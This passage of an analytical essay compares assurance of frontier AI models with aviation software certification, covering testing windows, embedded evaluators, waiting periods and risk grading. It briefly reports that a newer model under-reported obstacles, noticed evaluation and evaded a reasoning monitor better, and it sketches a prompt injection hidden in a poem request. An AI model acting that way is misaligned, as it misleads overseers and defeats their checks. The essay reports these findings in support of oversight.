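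Monitoring real use largely avoids that difficulty. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists it alongside fixed evaluations and adversarial audits. A company with 12 billion conversations a week collects a billion trials in 14 hours. However, these trials happen after release, when a catastrophic failure would harm real people, so monitoring can support a decision to keep a model in service but not the decision to release it.

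## Release intervals against the time assurance takes

Assurers have to gather the evidence for releasing a model beforehand, and that takes time. The release interval is the time between one version of a system and the next. The assurance duration runs from the day assurers receive a version to the day they deliver their conclusions. Those conclusions also have a validity period, which ends when the system in use has changed so much that they no longer describe it. If assurers start on the day a version enters service, and both periods run from that day, then

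useful life of the conclusions = validity period − assurance duration

If assurance takes longer than the interval between releases, its conclusions are out of date by the time they are ready. An authority can avoid this by keeping each version out of service until the assurers have finished, as aviation authorities do, but this delays the company's releases.

### How long avionics certification takes

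The FAA says certifying a new aircraft type takes five to nine years, and certifying a modified version of an existing type takes three to five. These figures cover the whole aircraft, not just its software. Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX, a modified version, in January 2012 and received it in March 2017.

Changing software that is already in service can take anywhere from days to years. The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019, after its second crash, and let it fly again in November 2020. The main task was correcting MCAS, but those 20 months also included new pilot training, wiring changes and a review by unusually wary regulators, so a routine update should take much less time. On 28 November 2025, Airbus warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data on its A320 family, and that about 6,000 aircraft needed a fix. Airbus could move quickly because, for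 most of them, the fix was to reinstall the previous version of the software, which authorities had already accepted. This took a few hours per aircraft, and by 1 December fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting.

Aircraft manufacturers can tolerate years of assurance because the result lasts. A type certificate normally has no expiry date, and an aircraft can stay in service for decades. If five years of assurance supports 25 years of flying, assurance takes a fifth as long as service. At the same ratio, a model replaced after six weeks would get about eight days of assurance. Outside evaluators of frontier models often get close to that, but the ratio does not show that eight days is enough.

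### How often companies release models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September. On 7 October, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update on two other models in the family. GPT-6.1 Terra followed on 26 October, with an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead of its own system card, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November. The Anthropic dates in the table come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which compiles disclosures by developers and evaluators.

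| Developer | Model | Date | Days since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol and Luna update | 7 October 2026 | 34 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October 2026 | 19 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | 22 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 56 |
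| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |

OpenAI's average interval that autumn was 25 days, but the figure depends on what counts as a release. GPT-6.2 Astra, the direct successor to GPT-6 Astra, came out 75 days after it. The Anthropic rows leave out Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released in October 2025. Including it would split the 56-day interval into intervals of 16 and 40 days. Six weeks is therefore a reasonable round figure for a busy developer, though three weeks and eleven weeks are both defensible.

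The pace of releases is also partly the developer's choice. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models from November to January and paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

### How long evaluators get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. That is probably true of standard tests, so the number of days is only a rough measure of effort.

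Disclosures since then mostly show windows of one to three weeks. In the table, METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio are independent organisations that test models, and UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute. The last row comes from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), and the other rows come from the compilation.

| Model | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
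| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's count) or three weeks (METR's) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
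| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most serious risks and evaluation methods. None of these windows is that long. The sample is skewed, since many evaluators disclose no duration and the companies' own testers usually have a model for longer than outsiders do. Still, the shortage of time has had at least one visible effect. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

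SecureBio's 18-day assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra shows what testers can achieve in a short window. SecureBio received the model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. With OpenAI's separate filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help evading the screening meant to catch dangerous biological orders, though earlier models had refused when tested in the same way. OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. But SecureBio received the configurations meant for launch only on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, so it had a week to test something close to what the public got on 17 November.

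### A three-month audit of a six-week model

Suppose a developer replaces its model every six weeks, and a 13-week audit of one model starts on the day of its release. When the auditors report, two successors will be out, the second for a week. At OpenAI's autumn pace of one release every 25 days, three would be out.

If findings don't carry over to successors, the report describes a model that the company stopped promoting seven weeks earlier. The report is still useful to customers who have stayed on the old version, and it may embarrass the company into improving its practices, but it can't justify confidence in the current model. Auditing every release doesn't solve this, because each report would still come out seven weeks after the company had moved on to a newer model.

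The company could instead hold each model back until its audit is complete. If audits can overlap, a new model would still come out every six weeks, but 13 weeks later than it otherwise would have. With a 13-week audit starting every six weeks, two or three would be under way at any time. The company would need about nine audits a year, which is a trivial expense at the $1 million mentioned earlier. It would also need two or three teams of qualified auditors, and if only one team existed, the release interval would stretch to 13 weeks. The main drawback is that customers would always be using a model about two generations old, which matters a great deal if competitors do not wait.

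If all findings carry over from one release to the next, one audit a year is enough. Realistically, only some will. Suppose each finding has a 90 per cent chance of remaining true from one release to the next, and so an 81 per cent chance of remaining true after two. If a safety case depends on ten such findings and they lapse independently, the chance that all ten still hold after two releases is only 12 per cent (0.81 to the tenth power). Nobody can tell which findings have lapsed without checking again.

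The step from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra gives some idea of which safety findings carry over between releases. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Mowshowitz, a blogger who works through each major system card, reviews OpenAI's comparison of the two models. Most alignment results were similar, particularly for long tasks. However, the new model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, showed more awareness of being evaluated, and in some tests was better at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning. OpenAI also found that resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) had weakened, and adjusted the model's refusals. Most of the September findings therefore still held in November, but several that matter for safety did not. SecureBio's finding about refusals supports the same conclusion.

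In aviation, assurers use delta assessment to re-check only what a change could have affected. For a retrained model, the hard part is knowing what the change could have affected.

### Reports on the company instead of the model

One response is to stop tying assurance to releases. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that every audit finding list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one fails. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, at regular intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a further review, and automated monitoring would cover whatever changes daily.

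Since February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy has provided for a risk report every three to six months that covers the company's models together. If the company released a model every six weeks, a six-monthly report would span about four releases. Assurance of anything that outlasts a single model would then not have to fit between releases. For example, if auditors find that the company's monitoring misses a tenth of its internal traffic, that finding remains true across releases until the monitoring is fixed. Such a report can also cover models that the company uses but has not released.

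A six-monthly report leaves the mismatch between release intervals and assurance time for anything that training can change. A model released a week after the report may have a dangerous ability that none of its predecessors had, and the next report could be almost six months away. A fixed interval also covers more change as development speeds up. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). At that rate, each six-monthly report has to cover what used to be nearly a year of progress.

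### Testing during training

Pre-release testing has another gap that no amount of extra time would close, because companies use new models internally before releasing them. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that internal use could already pose unacceptable risks, and that even storing a powerful model's weights risks theft. The Hugging Face break-in showed that the danger can precede release, since the models involved were still in testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that no examination of the final version could have caught the break-in.

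In September 2026 OpenAI announced that outside groups would be able to assess its models during training. As Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, noted, the company named no partner and set no terms of access, ten days after Altman had promised evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. Anthropic had already chosen the consultancy Accenture, which it will pay at least $1 billion over five years. If all of that buys evaluation, it comes to $200 million a year, or more than $20 million for each release at a six-week interval. (Anthropic itself wrote that the money ought to come from pooled or government funds.)

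Assurance can overlap with development if assessors start early. If training takes three months, a 13-week study that runs alongside it can finish at about the same time as the model. Assessors may also find a problem while it is still cheap to correct. But an assessment of a half-trained model may not hold for the finished one, because later training may remove the behaviour they found or add behaviour they never saw. Somebody still has to check the finished version, under the same time pressure as before.

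### Embedded assessors

OpenAI named its partners on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assignments are long by the standards of pre-release testing. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They will examine whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the company's alignment tests.

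At OpenAI's autumn pace, Apollo's four months of work would span nearly five releases. This would harm the work less than it would an ordinary audit, because much of it concerns training methods, monitors and tests that successive models share. If assessors discover that an alignment test fails to detect deception, the finding is useful for every model the company later puts through that test. Embedded assessors can also study internal use as it happens, which no pre-release window allows.

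How much the assessors can study is in dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners and the fact that OpenAI did this voluntarily. He also considers it a retreat from Altman's September pledge of employee-level access, and thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. Transluce concedes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations really seem able to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors may ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

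The most serious restriction for assurance may be the one on publication. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. It will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The findings will therefore reach some of the people who most need them and can act on them, but the public and OpenAI's competitors will have to rely on the committee's account. Apollo's terms are looser in one respect, since they allow it to report that OpenAI declined to confirm something Apollo had learned from employees.

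### A waiting period before internal use

None of these arrangements guarantees a minimum time. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), annawang proposes setting one by law. A developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, with an auditor. For a fixed number of days afterwards, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find, such as those that emerge only in long tasks or among many cooperating agents.

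The rule would apply once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident. Training could continue during the wait; annawang argues that blocking it as well would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

This proposal starts the clock before internal use, which closes the gap left by pre-release testing, and a faster pace of releases cannot shorten the wait. However, the lower end of its range, ten days, is well short of the 20 business days in the European code and would have accommodated about half of the windows listed above. Only the upper end, 90 days, comes within a day of the 13-week audit. A calendar period guarantees testers time, but not that they will use it well or that anyone will act on what they find.

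Anthropic has adopted a narrower version, under which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving later models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry. He would also require companies to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the wait mainly as a way to stop AI from speeding up its own development, but it is fairly weak for that purpose. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the wait in a forecast of how AI might come to far exceed human ability. A 60-day wait delayed that point by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers keep working with the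 previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

That weakness is partly an advantage for assurance, because a company can give testers two months with each model and lose much less than two months of research. It also means that the company relies on the previous model for most of the work in the meantime, so the assurance of that model needs to be sound.

Delaying only the public release would be worse. *Beware delaying public deployment* opposes such delays unless companies also hold back development and internal use. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI*, would instead let companies use only publicly released models for internal research. A company would then have a strong reason to release early, and any assurance it completed before release would cover internal research too. But testers would probably face more pressure to finish quickly, because each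 day of testing would delay the company's own researchers as well as its customers.

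## Grading rigour by risk when a model has no single function

Assurers who have only a few weeks with a model need to decide which parts of it to examine in that time. In aviation, engineers grade software and reserve the most rigorous work for software whose failure could bring down an aircraft. They assign the grades by analysing what each piece of software is for, but a general-purpose model has no fixed purpose.

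### How aviation allocates levels

Before anyone writes code, engineers list the aircraft's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped working or went wrong without warning. An altitude display that shows the wrong altitude is worse than a blank one, because pilots may believe the wrong altitude, whereas they can see that a display is blank and use the backup. The worst effect sets the function's design assurance level, and the software that performs the function inherits that level. Flight controls get Level A, while seat-back films usually get D or E.

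Redundancy can lower the level of rigour required. Under ARP4754, the guidelines for developing aircraft systems, if a catastrophe would require two independent components to both fail, the manufacturer may develop both to Level B, or one to Level A and the other to Level C.

The saving depends on how much software escapes the highest level. If a share s of the code needs Level A, and the rest costs a fraction r as much per line, then

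cost with grading / cost with everything at Level A = s + (1 − s) × r

In the earlier 27-million-line example, s and r were both one tenth, so grading cut the bill to 19 per cent. If half the code needed Level A, grading would cut it only to 55 per cent. Most of the saving comes from software at Levels D and E if we count only objectives, because 62 of the 71 apply at Level C.

Grading works only if engineers know what the software does, because otherwise they can't say what its failure would cause. They must also be able to isolate its functions from one another. When one program performs several functions, it is assigned the highest level that any of them requires, unless partitions stop a fault in one from reaching the others.

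### Poems, medicines and a power grid

Suppose one model writes poems, advises patients on their medicines and operates a power grid. A bad poem harms nobody, a wrong dose can kill a patient, and a bad switching decision can black out a region, including its hospitals. Assume that suitable assurance costs $100,000 for the poems, $10 million for the medical advice and $1 billion for the grid. Three separate systems would cost about $1.01 billion. Under aviation's rule for software without partitions, all three uses would need the same level of assurance as the grid, which would cost $3 billion.

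A real model performs far more than three tasks. Suppose it also performs 999 others as harmless as writing poems. Matching the rigour of assurance to each task's risk would then bring the total cost to only $1.11 billion, while assuring every task at the level required for the grid would cost about $1 trillion. The $1 trillion figure is too high, because evidence about the parameters the tasks share would apply to many of them at once. Still, most of what a general-purpose model does is low-risk, so grading would reduce its assurance costs more than it would an autopilot's.

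Whether the grid sets the level of rigour for the poems depends on what the two uses share. If a single agent controls the grid and also answers the public, somebody can hide an instruction to open a circuit breaker in a request for a sonnet. Every such request is then an input to the grid controller and needs the same scrutiny as its other inputs. If the grid company runs its own copy of the model, and only that copy has the controls, the public copy can't use them to cause a blackout. The poetry service can then have a lower level, though the grid company still needs the highest grade of evidence about the parameters the two copies share.

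Separate copies don't remove every danger. A visitor to the poetry service can ask about nerve agents, and the answer can do harm even though that copy isn't connected to any equipment. The public copy therefore doesn't need the level of rigour required for the grid, but it does need the level warranted by its most dangerous knowledge. Deploying a model for low-risk tasks lowers the required level only if something prevents other uses.

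Assurers also cannot partition the model internally. Many large models contain groups of parameters called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. But training determines which expert handles which text, and the experts share the rest of the network, so engineers cannot identify a medical expert and certify it separately.

Even a correct allocation may not last. Brundage and colleagues warn that a system can be unsafe even when its components are safe. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat may still enable harm as part of an agent that chains many tool calls. Adding a tool or loosening a filter can also make a system unsafe, so the poetry service would need a new hazard analysis if its owner gave it a web browser.

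The EU's AI Act grades applications by use, and its list of high-risk systems includes safety components in the supply of electricity. That helps a grid company, which knows how it will use a model. The model's developer does not know every use, so schemes for grading models grade them by something other than use.

| Scheme | What it measures | Who assigns the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation's design assurance levels | Worst effect of a function's failure | Manufacturer, with the authority's agreement |
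| EU threshold for systemic risk | Computation used in training | Law, with exceptions by the European Commission |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks | Dangerous capability, and sometimes use | The developer |
| AI Assurance Levels | Confidence in an audit's conclusions | Set by the scope and depth of the audit |

### Training compute

Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may apply the same duties to models below the threshold.

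This grade takes almost no work to assign. Training uses roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters crosses the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens. The developer can do this calculation before training begins, and the result is hard to dispute.

However, the threshold of 10^25 operations separates large developers from small ones and puts all the frontier models in one grade. On the accelerators assumed earlier, that many operations cost about $21 million, so a $500 million training run would use about 24 times as many. The threshold also gives the poetry service and the grid controller the same grade, because they have the same parameters.

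A fixed threshold for training computation becomes less informative as training methods improve. If the computation needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, after two years developers could match a model trained with 10^25 operations by using about 1.1 × 10^24. The new model would be just as dangerous but fall well below the threshold.

### Dangerous capability

The companies' own frameworks come closer to measuring danger. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* classes a model's capability as High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up new ones. The *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a High model, and during development too for a Critical one.

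OpenAI classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, named Astra the company's first Critical model. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly sets "critical capability levels" for separate areas of risk.

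Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. One covers models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and another covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. A third covers AI that can automate or dramatically speed up research, including research on AI. The fourth covers models that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge. This threshold most resembles aviation's method because it depends partly on how a model is used. A model could meet it while working inside an AI company but not while writing poems for the public.

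Early versions of Anthropic's policy were more like aviation's table of objectives. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they matched capabilities to "AI Safety Levels", each with a list of required controls, and the company promised to pause if it could not put those controls in place in time. Anthropic still uses the levels to describe its present safeguards, but it has stopped writing such lists for future models because it found them too rigid. It had also concluded that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels. Its policy now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that they have contained the relevant risk.

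Requiring a strong argument instead of a fixed list of objectives is probably sensible while nobody knows which controls will work, but it gives up much of what makes grading economical. A manufacturer working at Level C can look up its 62 objectives and knows when it has met them, whereas a developer that must make a strong argument has no clear point at which it is finished. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the argument about misaligned models alone has eight main claims and takes up more than 60 pages.

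Capability grades also take a lot of work to assign. Aviation engineers can set a level from a description of the function, but an AI developer usually has to train the model and then test it thoroughly. In 2024, Anthropic moved its comprehensive assessments from every three months to every six because teams had been running evaluations so often that they couldn't improve them. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out a Critical grade for Astra. OpenAI confirmed the grade 25 days later, and its releases that autumn were also 25 days apart on average.

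A developer can avoid some of this expense by assuming the higher grade until tests show otherwise. OpenAI did so with Astra in August, when it tightened security and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements. Whether testing first saves money depends on how likely the model is to qualify for the lower grade. Suppose the tests cost $1 million and the safeguards for the higher grade cost $50 million. If the model has a 10 per cent chance of proving safe enough for the lower grade, testing saves an expected $5 million in safeguards, which is more than the tests cost. If the chance is 1 per cent, the expected saving is $500,000, and the developer should install the safeguards without testing first. The cost of assigning the grade is therefore a serious objection mainly for models near a threshold. For models well above it, the main expense is showing that the safeguards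 work.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade the audit instead of the model. Each of their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) corresponds to a degree of confidence in the auditors' conclusions about a company. The readiness dates below are their estimates from January 2026, and those for levels 3 and 4 assume that significant investment would begin soon.

| Level | Duration | Access | Readiness | Rough price |
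|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; some internal information about the audited system | Already achievable | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to model internals; samples of training logs; internal safety documents; interviews across the company | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
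| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of computing; short-notice inspections; several independent audit teams | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

After a three-week audit at AAL-1, auditors might conclude that they found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-4, they could confirm that a company had followed an agreed restriction on training, even if the company was trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 audits may be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China, but they consider AAL-4 infeasible today and AAL-3 at least very difficult.

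By these criteria, the embedded assessments that OpenAI announced in November look most like AAL-2. Their rules cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, but the assessors lack the authority, which AAL-3 would require, to examine anything they choose.

The prices are very uncertain, as Brundage and colleagues say, and those for the upper levels look low. At the $400,000 per person-year assumed earlier, $5 million a year pays for about 12 people. That seems too few to continuously verify the computing, models and decisions of a company the size of Anthropic, whose contract with Accenture is worth at least 40 times that amount.

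AALs also differ from aviation's design assurance levels, which specify how much rigour a danger requires. An AAL describes how far to trust an audit, so an AAL-4 audit could establish with great confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. Somebody still has to decide which companies need which level. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, but they don't assign the other levels. A scheme like aviation's would need to connect the two kinds of AI grade, for instance by requiring AAL-3 for any developer with a Critical model.

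### More effort or different methods

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that critical systems need confidence orders of magnitude higher than everyday systems do, and that trying harder with everyday methods will not close the gap. In their view, a developer cannot move from the bottom to the top of a scale from 1 to 4 just by doing more of the same, although the numbering can give that impression. By the rule of three, demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion takes a million times as many failure-free tests as demonstrating a rate of one in a thousand.

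They give a nuclear example of a better method. Engineers can show that a civil reactor will not explode like an atomic bomb by pointing out that its core does not contain enough fissile material. This is much more convincing than calculating how unlikely a meltdown is to bring enough of it together in the right shape. Similarly, a model with no route to the grid's controls cannot operate them.

In aviation, the change of method that Bloomfield and Rushby describe comes between ordinary software and software that meets the standard at all. Levels A and B both start from detailed requirements traced to code and tests, which most everyday software lacks. Level A mostly adds stronger grounds for claims that developers already establish at Level B. Frontier models are still like ordinary software, because their developers rely on testing and red-teaming without a specification.

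AALs partly answer the objection, because the kind of evidence changes from one level to the next. Auditors rely largely on the company's statements at AAL-1, gather direct evidence at AAL-2 and inspect hardware at AAL-4. However, most of this evidence concerns whether the company is telling the truth. If red-teaming gives little confidence in a model's behaviour, proof that the company did it honestly adds little. Brundage and colleagues include extensive research on models' inner workings at AAL-3, but they accept that the best alignment techniques could still have unknown weaknesses. A high AAL is therefore necessary but not sufficient for strong confidence in a secretive company's model.

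### Grading the decision

Bloomfield and Rushby would also grade the decision that the evidence supports, by asking how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone noticed and whether recovery would be possible. The answers can differ greatly between decisions about the same model.

Suppose a flaw causes serious harm in one conversation in 10 million. If OpenAI gave the model to 1 per cent of its users and withdrew it after a day, the model would have about 17 million conversations and cause one or two such harms. If OpenAI released it to everyone and took four weeks to notice the flaw, the model would have 48 billion conversations and cause 4,800 harms. If a company published the parameters for anyone to download, it could not withdraw the model. A small trial can therefore reasonably go ahead on weaker evidence than a full release, and a full release on weaker evidence than publication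 of the parameters.

Grading rigour by decision suits general-purpose models because a company knows what it is about to decide even when it doesn't know how people will use the model. Current frameworks already do some of this. OpenAI's Critical grade applies to the decision to continue development, and Anthropic's threshold for misaligned models depends on how much access the company gives them. But being able to reverse a decision doesn't help if the first failure is catastrophic or leaks a secret, so those cases need strong evidence before even a small trial.

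### Who assigns the grade

A company that grades its own model has an obvious reason to grade it low, since a higher grade brings more safeguards, more scrutiny and perhaps a delay. The frameworks leave plenty of room for this. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because their thresholds rested on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the final decision. The policy requires outside review if a risk report covers a model above the threshold for automated AI research and omits important information, but the company itself largely judges whether both conditions hold. (A trust that elects most of Anthropic's board can also request a review.)

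Companies can change the scale they use to grade a model's risk, as well as the grade itself. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework in August while still assessing Astra. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and again in July. In July it clarified that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help. Such changes may be improvements, and Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to define, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is correcting its criteria or adjusting them for convenience.

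The grades of autumn 2026 nonetheless went against the companies' apparent interest. OpenAI graded Astra Critical. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had judged in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the announcement concerns the direction of the company's research.

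These cases show that companies sometimes grade themselves high, but they are weak evidence that self-grading works when a high grade has greater consequences for the company. OpenAI released Astra within days of the Critical grade, and Anthropic's policy no longer includes its original promise to pause. A high grade may even help advertise a powerful model. Companies would have a much stronger incentive to grade low if the higher grade meant years of work, as Level A does in aviation.

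Laws have started to give the companies' frameworks some force. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document that applies its framework to California's law and the EU's code of practice. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates the developer's own framework. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about eight minutes. Fining companies for breaking their own commitments also gives them a reason to commit to less.

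The obvious remedy is for someone other than the developer to assign the grade. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate. Amodei has proposed legislation that would include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. Outside graders would need access to unreleased models and enough time and money to run the same expensive tests as the developer. They would also need the authority to insist on the higher grade when a model was close to a threshold and the results were unclear.

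## Restricting intended use to make assurance affordable

A company that can't foresee how people will use its model can sell it for only a few purposes. A system's intended use is the set of tasks, users and conditions it has been assured for, and a smaller set leaves less to examine. The general-purpose model described earlier could be used in about 20 million situations, counting each combination of task, user and tools as one. If a power company licenses the same model only to draft maintenance schedules for its own engineers, with one fixed set of tools, assurers have just one situation to examine. They can study it in depth and ask the engineers what might go wrong.

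Restricting the intended use also reduces exposure. Suppose the engineers make a million requests a year, and society will accept at most one catastrophic failure a year. By the rule of three, demonstrating that the system meets this target takes 3 million trials without a catastrophic failure, which would cost $30,000 at a cent each. Demonstrating the same for a chatbot with OpenAI's traffic would cost $19 billion.

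That comparison overstates the narrow product's advantage. If 624,000 such products replaced the chatbot, and each were allowed one catastrophe a year, the total could reach 624,000 a year. To keep the total at one, each product would have to fail as rarely per use as the chatbot, and would need its own 1.9 trillion trials unless the makers could share evidence. Dividing the same traffic among more products therefore saves nothing, and narrowing saves money mainly because assurers know where to look and because dangerous uses are removed.

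### Certified functions and permitted roads

The FAA does not certify software on its own. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that this is because hazards lie in a system's surroundings, so nobody can judge whether a program is safe without knowing its function, the aircraft and the operating conditions. The same autopilot code would need a new safety argument in an aircraft that handles differently.

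Regulators of self-driving cars use an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions an automated system is designed for, such as road types, speeds and weather. The first United Nations rules for automated lane keeping, adopted in 2020, allowed it only up to 60 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing lanes. Those limits removed several of the hardest hazards before testing began. A later amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h.

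Mercedes won German approval for a system under these rules in 2021. In January 2026 Handelsblatt reported that the company was leaving it out of the revised S-Class because demand was low and costs were high. A restricted product can still sell well if it does a whole job within its limits. Waymo's robotaxis also have a restricted domain, which the company extends city by city, but they give hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week. They replace the driver completely within those cities, while the Mercedes system took over mainly in motorway traffic jams.

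### Machine learning in aircraft

EASA is taking a similar approach to machine learning. It grades autonomy as background analysis (Level 0), assistance (Level 1), cooperation under human oversight (Level 2) or advanced automation (Level 3), where people may have little or no opportunity to intervene. It still uses the letters A to E to grade the worst effect of a failure.

| Document | Latest status | Learning covered | Main limit |
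|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Final, March 2024 | Supervised, some unsupervised | Nothing at Levels A or B |
| EASA's first proposed AI rules | Comments closed March 2026 | Supervised and unsupervised | Autonomy Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft, June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | AI built for specific jobs |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Supervised, fixed before use | Nothing above Level C |

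In Issue 02, EASA accepts supervised learning (training on labelled examples) only up to Level C and unsupervised learning only at Level D. It cites limited operating experience and a lack of accepted ways to meet some of the harder objectives. The draft of Issue 03 (EASA, 2026) adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and Level 3 autonomy. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's guide to the draft, quotes it as placing artificial general intelligence outside "what can presently be certified". The draft allows off-the-shelf language models, but strictly limits how critical their tasks may be.

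Concept papers are not binding. The proposed rules would be, but EASA had still not responded to comments on them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the rules to separate parts of aviation.

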